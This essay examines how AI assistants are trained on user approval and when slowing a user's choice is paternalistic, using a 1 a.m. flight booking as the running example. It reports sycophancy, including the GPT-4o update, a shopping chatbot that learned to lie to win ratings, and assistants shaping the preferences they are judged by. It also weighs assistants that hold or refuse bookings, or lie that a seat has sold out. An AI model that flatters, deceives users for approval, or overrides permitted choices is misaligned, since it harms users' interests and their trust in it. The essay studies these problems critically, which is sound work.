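The first term in each line covers the time when system 2 enjoys the app. The second covers the time afterwards, when system 1 keeps the user there without any benefit. System 2 foresees this, so the user never opens the app if welfare would be negative.

The table shows what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Change to the content | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
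|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| It stays interesting for longer | 0.833 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| It is harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| It is harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| It is slightly harder again | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counts items sees the same rise from 5 to 6 in the second and third rows, but users gain in one case and lose in the other. If the company keeps making the content harder to put down, use rises to about 7.5 items, where welfare is zero. Beyond that point, the user quits and use collapses.

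Compelling content isn't always bad. Suppose raising p also makes the items more enjoyable, so that v is 1.5 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Viewing keeps rising until p is about 0.86, when the user looks at nearly 11 items and again gains nothing.

The items could also be an assistant's replies. If each reply ends with an inviting question about the quarrel, the user may still be typing at 3 a.m., long after the conversation stopped helping. But the model doesn't fit errands well, since an assistant that books a flight in one minute serves its user better than one that takes an hour. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones, which many of the philosophers discussed earlier would dispute.

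### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes it as "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions". Such an assistant would have been especially bad for the user who wants to fly after a quarrel. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

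OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 higher on thumbs ratings. The flattering answer earns less total reward than the frank one if thumbs ratings make up 20 percent of the total (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04), but more if they make up 30 percent (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09). These numbers are invented. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

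OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but users who tried it rated it well, and the company went ahead. The update had trained the model to win the same kind of quick approval, so those users' ratings were a poor check on it.

OpenAI defended thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Both can be right, since a thumbs-down can report a real mistake, such as booking the wrong date, while a thumbs-up may only mean that the user enjoyed the answer. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

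### Flattery and the people who receive it

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of a common tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and found they approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time when given 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also approved in 47 percent of cases where users described something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

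The first and last of these figures count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such answers to about 885 of 3,027 general requests for advice, so most answers did neither. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the models had to give a one-word verdict in the Reddit test, which left no room for nuance. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

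They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed half of the AIs to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and half to treat it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, participants who got the approving AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who got the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

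Yet participants rated the approving AI's answers about 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants wrote to the other person after reading the answer. Of those who had read a disapproving answer, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the answer came from a human changed how right people felt, although they trusted the answer more when told it came from a human.

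The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. People who prefer "you were right" to "you were wrong" might like a tactful, two-sided answer even better. The researchers say that in practice, people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured everything straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether participants who felt vindicated wished later that someone had challenged them.

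The approving answers were much less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. For the user at 1 a.m., this omission may matter more than the praise, because thinking about the other person's side of the quarrel might change whether the user wants to leave.

### What users approve of and what they regret

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harm in real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could push a user toward any of these states. Human readers saw only summaries of groups of conversations.

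Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

About 270 conversations, or 0.018 percent, showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message drafted by the assistant, and then regretted it. "I should have listened to my own intuition" was a typical reaction. They had asked for the message and often accepted it word for word, so the assistant had satisfied a momentary want. The true number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message the next day may not return to say so.

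The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users who never find out that an answer misled them can't mark it down for that. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, and the researchers had identified many of those cases by expressions of regret.

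Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People may also ask risky questions on days when they are especially grateful for any reply. The ratings therefore don't prove that users prefer to be misled, but they do show that a developer can't rely on them to detect when users are misled.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the preference models that developers use in training. They wrote 360 requests that invited a disempowering answer, such as a user asking to be told what to do, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. The answers that the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the rest. The developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it didn't show the slant towards disempowering answers found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down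 ratings. But it didn't favour the safer answers either, so training with it would have left the problem roughly unchanged.

### Asking again after the outcome

One remedy is to collect ratings later, when people know how things turned out. Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and it would be wrong to let thousands of people make bad purchases to get their feedback. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the outcomes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

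They tried it on a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot because the shop doesn't show the specifications. The customer decides whether to buy, then learns from the simulator whether the television has 8K, and only then rates the conversation. The simulator can predict the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task, all from a language model playing the customer.

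They then tested two chatbots on 200 real people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each participant shopped for an item that had to meet a set requirement, then rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. The researchers counted a buyer's choice to return the item as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
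|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying an item that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price available divided by the price paid, so paying 500 euros when a suitable television cost 400 had a value of 0.8. A developer who saw only the first row of the table would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

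The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to lie, for example by claiming that televisions had 8K when they didn't. Hindsight training largely stopped this. It also raised the original model's score on a test of avoiding made-up facts in other subjects from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. But it is easy to check whether a television has 8K. To simulate the outcome of the 640-euro flight, a developer would have to predict whether the user will make up with the person they quarrelled with and what the trip will mean to them a month later. The assistant could also please the user at 1 a.m. without saying anything false.

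Later ratings have their own biases. The buyer in the beta-delta example gets pleasure worth 110 from the purchase, so if the later costs were only 100, the purchase would be worth making. But if the assistant asks for a rating on the day the bill arrives, the pleasure is in the past and may count for half as much. The buyer then compares 55 with 100 and calls the purchase a mistake. Training on that rating would produce an assistant that discourages purchases people are right to make. Ratings also reflect luck, such as a weekend of rain. Developers could reduce both problems by asking at several points in time and averaging over many users.

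### Helping people think before they rate

A developer can also improve people's judgements by helping them reflect first. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that learns one person's standards through conversation. It groups similar examples of an AI agent's behaviour and shows the person one from each group. The person explains what is right or wrong with each example. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might have overlooked, and the person says whether those matter and why.

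Next, the system looks for a new case where it is least sure of the person's verdict, using this measure:

Uncertainty = 1 − |probability of "acceptable" − probability of "unacceptable"|

The system asks about a case with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which has an uncertainty of 0.9, rather than one with 0.95 and 0.05, which has an uncertainty of 0.1. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases on the person's behalf, replacing a reward model trained on everybody's ratings.

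In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a simple computer game was behaving respectfully towards the others. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each person labelled 50 further cases to test the system's predictions. The system was 9 to 12 percent more accurate than a version that collected explanations without the reflective questions.

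The study had only thirty participants, all from one university. The improvement may have come partly from the system having more text to work with. The participants also labelled the test cases soon after the conversation, when they were likely to apply the standards they had just put into words. A better test would have them label the cases again a month later.

An assistant could use the same method for spending. On a calm afternoon, it could show the user five past purchases, including a pair of shoes and a flight booked after a quarrel, and ask which they are glad about. If the user regrets the shoes but not the flight, the assistant has learned that their concern is clutter rather than late-night decisions.

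### Inferring preferences from biased choices

A third approach infers preferences from what people do rather than from ratings. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman argued that a system which assumes people choose rationally will mistake their lapses for preferences. Their system instead models the lapses, including false beliefs and impatience. It compares many combinations of preferences and biases, and gives more weight to those that best explain the observed behaviour.

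Their examples involve someone choosing where to eat in a small town. Suppose the person passes a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café and buys a doughnut there, although another doughnut shop was closer to home. Someone who just wanted a doughnut would pick the farther shop perhaps 10 percent of the time. Someone who set out for the café and is easily tempted might give in at that shop 60 percent of the time. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person meant to eat at the café is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. A system that assumed people choose rationally would have concluded that this person likes doughnuts best.

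The conclusion depended on there being a second shop. If there had been only one, and every route passed it, both explanations would have fitted about equally well. Most purchases an assistant sees are like the one-shop case. The three buyers below each get immediate pleasure worth 110 and pay costs later.

| β | Later costs | How large the costs feel when buying | Pleasure minus actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|
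| 1 | 98 | 98 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 98 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 98 | −86 |

All three buy. The first is right to, the second is making a mistake, and the third is making a worse one. An assistant could watch a hundred such purchases and still not be able to tell which were mistakes. The company that Kleinberg and colleagues describe has the same problem with its six-item sessions.

Seeing the buyers in different situations helps the assistant tell them apart. A week in advance, the first buyer would still say yes and the others would say no. To distinguish the other two, the assistant would need to see them plan for purchases of different sizes, since one would agree in advance to anything that brings pleasure worth more than 140 and the other only above 196. But new information can also cause a reversal, for instance if a buyer with no bias learns during the week that the shop accepts returns.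 Evans and colleagues' method can include that possibility too, but only if somebody thinks of it. If the true explanation is left out, the system will still pick one of the others, perhaps with great confidence.

Asking people is therefore still useful. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could combine its behavioural data with even a small amount of other information, and a short survey asking a few hundred users about regret might be enough to distinguish the second row of their case from the third.

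### Changing what people come to approve

Another weakness of training on later approval is that an assistant that talks to someone every day can influence what they later approve of. Suppose a user values thrift in January, and a developer trains the assistant on how satisfied users are in June. The scores in this table are invented.

| What happens between January and June | Score by January's values | Score by June's values |
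|---|---|---|
| The assistant mentions savings when relevant, and the user's values stay the same | 7 | 7 |
| The assistant praises every impulsive trip until the user thinks thrift is dull | 3 | 9 |
| The user takes a few trips, finds out what travel is like and comes to love it | 4 | 9 |

Training on June's scores favours the second row over the first. Training reinforces whatever behaviour came before high scores, so this can happen without the assistant planning to manipulate anyone. Using January's scores would avoid this, but it would count the third row as a failure, although many people would call it learning.

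In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward an AI for influencing them. They then compared eight ways of defining success when preferences change, such as judging by a person's initial values or by their final ones. Each definition either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that it ruled out much of what makes an assistant useful. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

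Hindsight training doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant can influence the preferences that users later judge it by. Liang and colleagues separate the forecast of the outcome from what the chatbot said, but they take the customer's preferences as given. That is reasonable for the purchase of one television, but less so when an assistant has spent six months telling someone they deserve a treat. The conversations with Claude show a similar failure, since most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed no regret. Asking those users again later might have brought more approval.

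Reflective dialogue can also steer people. Blair and colleagues' system suggests features that a person may have overlooked, and it is meant to help people form preferences as well as report them. If an assistant always reminded users of their savings and never of their families, they might gradually become thriftier and sincerely say that they had thought their choices through.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should aim to govern how an assistant influences preferences, because it will influence them anyway. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation and empowering. By these standards, the second row of the table does worse than the third. The user may endorse the change in both, but in the second they heard only praise for travelling and nothing about its drawbacks. The standards are hard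 to turn into a training signal, though, because somebody has to decide when encouragement becomes manipulation, and the company that sells the assistant may prefer to count more as encouragement.

Both rows have the same scores in June, so a developer could not tell them apart with any satisfaction survey. The developer would have to look at what happened in between, for example whether the assistant mentioned the bank balance before the third trip, and whether similar users who had talked to the assistant less changed in the same way.

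## Paternalism objections to slowing a user down

Even if a developer could accurately measure a user's later judgement, it would still need a reason to make the user wait for it. A user who asks an assistant to book a flight at 1 a.m. hasn't asked it to judge whether they are calm enough to buy one. If the assistant holds the order anyway, it may be treating an adult like a child, which is the usual complaint against paternalism.

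### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) defined paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, interests or values. Dworkin later split the idea into three conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*: the act limits someone's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe the person will benefit.

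Each condition for paternalism excludes some cases. Mentioning the user's savings doesn't limit their liberty, and Dworkin didn't count laws that only make sellers disclose information as paternalistic. If the flight is blocked under the user's own 300-euro rule, they consented to that, at least when they set the rule. A bank that stops the payment to protect itself from fraud isn't acting for the user's good.

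The philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the distinction between soft and hard paternalism, basing it on whether a person's choice is voluntary. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a bystander can't warn him because the man speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might stop him anyway.

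Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that the harm people do to themselves through a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. But in a passage that Arneson (1980) quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism*, he allowed temporary intervention to establish whether a choice is voluntary.

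It also matters whether the assistant questions the user's means or their ends. If the user is flying to see their sister and she is away, stopping them for a moment serves what they want. Philosophers call this weak paternalism. Stopping them because the assistant ranked saving money above family would be strong paternalism, which overrides a person's ends.

### From a question to a refusal

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use "paternalism" more broadly than Dworkin did. Their "libertarian paternalism" includes nudges, changes in how options appear that predictably alter behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing incentives. A reminder about savings is a nudge, so it counts as paternalism for them but not for Dworkin. The table otherwise uses Dworkin's and Feinberg's definitions.

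| What the assistant does at 1 a.m. | Does it limit the user's liberty? | Kind of paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Books the flight | No | None |
| Mentions the savings, then books | No | None, though it is a nudge |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and accepts the answer | Barely | Soft, if any |
| Holds the order until 9 a.m. unless the user says "now" | Slightly | Soft |
| Holds the order even if the user says "now" | Yes | Soft if the user can't think clearly, hard if they can |
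| Refuses because the trip is a bad idea | Yes, though they can book elsewhere | Hard |
| Claims falsely that the seat has sold out | Yes, and they can't tell | Hard, and a lie |

A refusal arguably doesn't limit the user's liberty, because they can still book on the airline's website. In a similar case from the encyclopedia entry, a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money leaves that child's share to a sibling to look after. The child has no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interferes with anyone's liberty. But the user has a stronger claim on the assistant, because the money is theirs and the assistant's job is to act for them. Lying that the seat has gone is worse than refusing, because a user who believes the lie won't try the airline.

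The fifth row is hard to classify. Suppose a developer made the hold compulsory for every non-refundable purchase after midnight. Grossmann notes that Sunstein calls paternalism soft when it preserves freedom of choice. The hold meets that standard, because everyone can still buy the flight at 9. By Feinberg's standard, it is soft only for users whose choice isn't voluntary enough, but it would also delay a nurse who has compared fares for a month and is booking after a late shift. In *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) calls interference hard when the person's choice is *known* to be voluntary enough. The developer may not know this about the nurse, but could easily find out by asking her.

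The bridge example suggests that a soft delay may last only as long as it takes to find out what the person knows. An assistant can find that out in ten seconds. Once the user has said that they know the price, remember the savings and want to go, ignorance no longer justifies the delay, and only their anger might.

Dworkin thought strong emotion could sometimes justify an enforced wait. He reasoned that everyone knows they could one day be very afraid or depressed, so rational people might agree in advance to a waiting period before suicide, as an insurance policy. But he had in mind decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. A non-refundable flight is hard to reverse but usually neither far-reaching nor dangerous, so his argument would better support making an assistant wait before cashing in somebody's whole pension than before booking the flight.

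Dworkin also proposed two limits on paternalistic laws, and both make sense for assistants. The authorities must prove that the harm is real and likely, and use the least restrictive measure that works, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. An assistant that can get the user a refundable fare therefore shouldn't impose a hold.

### Weighing those who err against everyone else

Camerer and colleagues, whose idea of asymmetric paternalism came up at the start, proposed a test for such measures. In their article of 2003, a rule passes if:

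pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who would otherwise make a mistake, B is their average gain from the rule, and C is its average cost to everyone else. I is the cost of implementing the rule, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits. The earlier calculation for holding a single order was this test without I and ΔΠ.

The following numbers are invented. The 640-euro flight is a complete waste for people who are making a mistake. If the assistant asks a one-line question, one in eight of these people drops the flight, so their average benefit, B, is 640/8 = 80 euros. Everybody else loses 50 cents' worth of time and patience, so C is 0.50 euros. If the assistant instead imposes an overnight hold, half of the people making a mistake drop the flight, and the other half lose time and sleep worth 40 euros. B is then 0.5 × 640 − 0.5 × 40 = 300 euros, and C, the loss to everybody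 else, is 40 euros. Either measure costs 5 cents per request to run, and the airline loses 100 euros on each dropped booking because it has to resell the seat for less.

If 10 percent of users are making a mistake, the results per request are:

Question: 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.05 − 1.25 = 6.25

Hold: 0.1 × 300 − 0.9 × 40 − 0.05 − 5 = −11.05

The question passes and the hold fails. The hold would pass only if more than about 14 percent of users were making a mistake.

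An assistant may know enough about its users to divide them into groups. Of 700 people asking it to book a flight, perhaps 500 have planned the trip for weeks, and 2 percent of them are making a mistake. The other 200 have just quarrelled with someone and have previously cancelled bookings they made in anger, and 30 percent of them are making a mistake.

| Users | Share making a mistake | Question | Overnight hold |
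|---|---|---|---|
| All 700 | 10% | 6.25 | −11.05 |
| The 500 who planned the trip | 2% | 0.81 | −34.25 |
| The 200 who just quarrelled | 30% | 19.85 | 46.95 |

Holding all 700 orders causes net harm worth 7,735 euros, while holding only the 200 does good worth 9,390 euros. A law written without information about the individual buyer has to apply the hold to all 700.

However, 140 of those 200 people made no mistake and lost a night. The hold still passes the test because the test counts only money. Dworkin wanted a stricter standard of proof and suggested that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. Taken literally, this would rule out a compulsory hold unless more than two-thirds of the people it stopped were making a mistake, and wasting 640 euros rarely ruins anyone. The conflict largely disappears if the user can end the hold with one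 word. The 140 then lose little more time than they would answering a question, although some of the 60 will also end the hold.

A question may do more than 50 cents' worth of harm. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) reviews research in which calorie labels affected people without self-control problems more than people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks showed the same pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A reminder about savings could likewise have the most effect on thrifty people who don't need it. If 2 percent of users who are right to travel dropped a trip worth 200 euros more to them than it cost, C for the question would rise to 4.50 euros. If the airline's lost sales were counted too, the result would fall to 0.85 for all users and to −5.07 for those who had planned the trip. The assistant should therefore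 not ask the question of users who had planned the trip.

Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, tested individual treatment in a small simulation. Two AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury one, and Nagaraj made one of them easily swayed towards luxury against its own values. General advice in favour of practicality didn't help this agent, but it did help to prompt the agent to consult its own values after it had picked the luxury car. The simulation is weak evidence about people, because Nagaraj gave the agent definite values to return to, which a user may not have.

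### What the user knows and the assistant doesn't

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that society interferes on general presumptions that may be wrong or may not fit the case. A user knows what was said in a quarrel and who is waiting at the other end of a flight, while the assistant may know only the fare and that the user mentioned saving money.

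In Dworkin's account of Mill's critics, James Fitzjames Stephen complained that nobody had proved that adults know and pursue their interests so well that compulsion can never help them. H. L. A. Hart thought Mill assumed everyone had the psychology of a middle-aged man with settled desires. Sunstein adds in The New York Review of Books that outsiders may know the probabilities better, since many people are unrealistically optimistic. An assistant might know, for instance, that a user has cancelled four of the last five flights they booked at night. But it can tell the user this in one sentence, so knowing it is a reason to speak rather than to block the purchase.

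Mill thought people are generally the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for those who decide irrevocably what will be best for them in the distant future, before they have any experience to judge by. His argument for trusting the user's judgement is therefore stronger when they are booking a weekend away than when they are buying a one-way ticket to a country they have never visited.

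Dworkin found a second argument in Mill that doesn't depend on how well people choose. It holds that choosing for oneself is part of being an independent person and has value even when the choice is poor. If so, a compulsory hold would wrong the user even if nine out of ten such bookings were mistakes. Asking the user a question wouldn't, because the user still makes the choice. Mill accepted one restriction, a ban on selling oneself into slavery. Dworkin derives from it the narrow principle that restrictions can be justified when they preserve a wider range of freedom. Spending 640 euros hardly reduces anyone's future freedom, though gambling away the rent might.

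In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argued that a planner trying to improve on people's choices would have to know their true preferences, the size of each bias, how the biases interact, what people already do to control themselves, and how all of this varies from person to person.

Correcting one bias can make a user's decision worse if that bias was offsetting another. A trip might give immediate pleasure worth 130 and have later costs of 120, which makes it worth taking. A gloomy user expects the pleasure to be worth only 100, but with a β of 0.7 the costs feel like 84, so they go. If an assistant persuaded them to give the later costs full weight, they would compare 100 with 120 and stay at home, because the assistant would have corrected their impatience but not their gloom. Users may also have safeguards the assistant can't see, such as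 ringing a brother before spending more than 500 euros. If the assistant starts checking their purchases, they may stop ringing him.

An assistant can learn far more about one user than a government can, but it often can't tell from purchases alone which ones were mistakes. The better reply to Rizzo and Whitman is that gentle measures need less knowledge. An assistant can ask whether saving still matters without knowing the user's biases, because the user supplies the answer. The objection is strongest against compulsory holds, which require estimates of p, B and C.

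Robert Sugden, who values opportunity above satisfied preferences, would object that a compulsory hold takes an opportunity away, even if the user is later glad of it. A defender of the hold could reply that the purchase removes opportunities too, since it leaves the user with 640 euros less to spend. But every purchase does that. This answer is convincing for one flight, but less so for someone who does the same thing every weekend and wishes somebody would stop them, although that person can set a rule for themselves.

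### Choice engines

Sunstein is fairly hopeful that AI can help people without overruling them. He describes "choice engines", tools that ask people about their situation and preferences and then recommend options. One might recommend retirement plans, for example, since a plan that suits people in their thirties may not suit those in their sixties. He distinguishes degrees of paternalism. A simple menu of options need not be paternalistic, a moderately paternalistic engine might ask "are you sure you want to?" or require extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one would forbid some choices.

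His main example is cars. In one study he cites, buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. Regulators can respond with fuel economy standards, which apply to everyone. The US government estimated in 2012 that its standards would bring $633 billion in benefits, 84 percent of it from drivers' fuel savings. That gain is real if drivers had overlooked the savings, but much of it disappears if they knew about them and preferred a faster car. With a choice engine, no one has to decide which is true for the whole population. It can show each buyer the fuel costs over five years and rank the cars "Good, Better, and Best", and the buyer can still choose the faster car.

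At 1 a.m., a choice engine might list tonight's flight for 640 euros, the same flight with a refundable ticket for 700, Thursday's flight for 300, and the option of staying. It might then recommend whichever seems best given what the user has told it, but it shouldn't assume that waiting is best. Sunstein warns that patience has drawbacks too, and that impatience can lead people to make valuable changes, such as leaving a bad relationship. He also concedes that an AI system may itself be biased.

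### Is doing as asked neutral?

Defenders of slowing users down often argue that an assistant influences choices even when it simply obeys. Thaler and Sunstein point out that any way of presenting options makes some more likely to be chosen, so somebody has to decide how to present them. *The Last Temptation of Claude*, a Cosmos Institute essay, goes further, arguing that an always-ready assistant removes the occasions on which people would have deliberated. Booking a flight used to mean spending a quarter of an hour comparing fares and typing in card details, and some angry people must have given up on the payment page. An assistant that asks a ten-second question restores only a small part of that pause.

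This argument supports a reminder, and perhaps a pause that the user can decline, but not a compulsory hold. People use assistants partly to avoid the payment page, and if every lost inconvenience counted as lost reflection, a developer could justify almost any obstacle. The essay also includes no measurements of how much deliberation people lose. Its point about presentation is sound, but it covers only decisions that the assistant can't avoid, such as which fare to show first, and withholding a booking isn't one of them.

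### Condescension, scale and money

Even a short question can be insulting. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein phrases the objection as "Who do you think you are?" and answers that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. An assistant that takes this seriously accepts the user's first no. It should also choose its words carefully. Sunstein notes that calorie labels can leave people sad and ashamed, and "You said you were saving" could do the same to someone who has just been crying.

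Being open about the purpose of the question may help. In a study of end-of-life care cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a default option worked just as well when researchers told people they had set it because defaults usually work. So an assistant could probably say "I ask this about all non-refundable fares at night, and you can switch it off" without making the question useless, although a question may not work the same way as a default.

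If a developer sets the wrong threshold for slowing users down, the mistake affects every user at once, while a friend who misjudges someone's mood spoils only one evening. Users may also disagree about what counts as an improvement. In a series of experiments, Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum found that people on the left mostly supported nudges when the examples had liberal aims and opposed them when the aims were conservative, and people on the right did the opposite. If a developer asks users whether its reminders to save money are fair, their answers may mainly reflect whether they approve of saving.

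Letting users choose how much the assistant intervenes would reduce the problem, but many people never change a default, so the company would still be choosing for them. Nagaraj warns that the design of an AI system can tilt people's reflection towards whatever the system treats as important, and suggests safeguards such as dissenting explanations and displays of uncertainty. For the flight, the assistant could give the best reason for going and the best reason for staying, and say that it doesn't know which matters more.

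The company may also have selfish motives. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias accepts that a government run by angels ought sometimes to be paternalistic, but complains that Camerer and colleagues say too little about the people who actually make laws. Sunstein has the same worry about choice engines, which could enrol workers in retirement plans with high fees. A selfish company could easily misuse the test. The hold on all 700 users lost 11.05 euros per request. If the assistant's maker earned a fee of 12 euros per held request by showing rival fares, it could count that fee as a benefit, leave out the loss to the firms that pay it, and report a gain of 95 cents. Such a hold isn't paternalism under Dworkin's third condition, because the company isn't acting only for the user's good.

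### How people restrict strangers

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) studied why people restrict others' choices when they have nothing to gain from it. Participants decided which of three options would be available to a stranger. Each option paid some money that day and some six months later, and options that paid more on the day paid less in total.

| On the day | Half a year later | Total |
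|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 |
| €2 | €9 | €11 |
| €4 | €2 | €6 |

Fifteen percent of the participants withheld the middle option, and 31 percent withheld the last one. They could have written the stranger a message or marked an option as inadvisable instead, so they weren't removing options merely for lack of another way to express an opinion. Most believed the restrictions helped.

When the researchers postponed all the payments, so that nobody could have money immediately, participants demanded slightly more patience, so they weren't trying to correct present bias. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general. Yet impatience can be sensible. The Cosmos Institute essay illustrates this with the marshmallow experiments, in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. A child whose family often breaks promises has good reason not to wait.

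Participants also projected their own ideals onto others. Ambuehl and colleagues found that patient participants were stricter than impatient ones, as we would expect if people want others to live up to their own standards. If people were instead protecting others from an impatience they regretted in themselves, the impatient participants would have been stricter. Participants also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they did, so they misjudged how often their restrictions would matter. The same tendencies appeared in their political views, with light drinkers more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

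They did respond to information about the strangers, demanding much more patience from those who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than from those who were content to be impatient.

The participants made decisions about small sums in a laboratory, but a product team deciding which purchases to hold faces a similar task. A team of careful savers may overestimate how many users would welcome a hold. Before restricting anyone, the team should ask users whether they are unhappy with their late-night purchases.

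### Adding a wait to a limit

People who accept that a short hold is harmless may still worry about what comes next. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Little Brother Is Watching You* (2009), warned that mild paternalism could lead to stronger kinds. Sunstein grants that supporters of nudges might back mandates and bans if the evidence is very strong. Holds could also make stronger paternalism less likely, because a developer that can hold an order may feel less need to refuse it.

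Grossmann's experiment with the 25 boxes also tested whether people would replace a hard measure with a soft one. Of the 2,702 Americans who could set a cap, one group could also decide whether the player had to wait a day. If those who imposed a wait saw it as a milder way to reach the same goal, they should have relaxed the cap. The table compares them with a group whose players chose immediately.

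| | Cap only | Cap and optional wait |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed a cap | 67.9% | 64.5% |
| Imposed a wait | Not available | 38.7% |
| Did either or both | 67.9% | 78.0% |
| Average cap | 17.4 boxes | 17.7 boxes |

Many rule-makers imposed a wait, but it didn't replace the cap. About a quarter of those who had both tools used both, and another 13.5 percent imposed only a wait. The average cap was nearly the same whether or not a rule-maker had also imposed a wait. Making the wait available mainly increased the share of rule-makers who interfered at all, by about ten percentage points.

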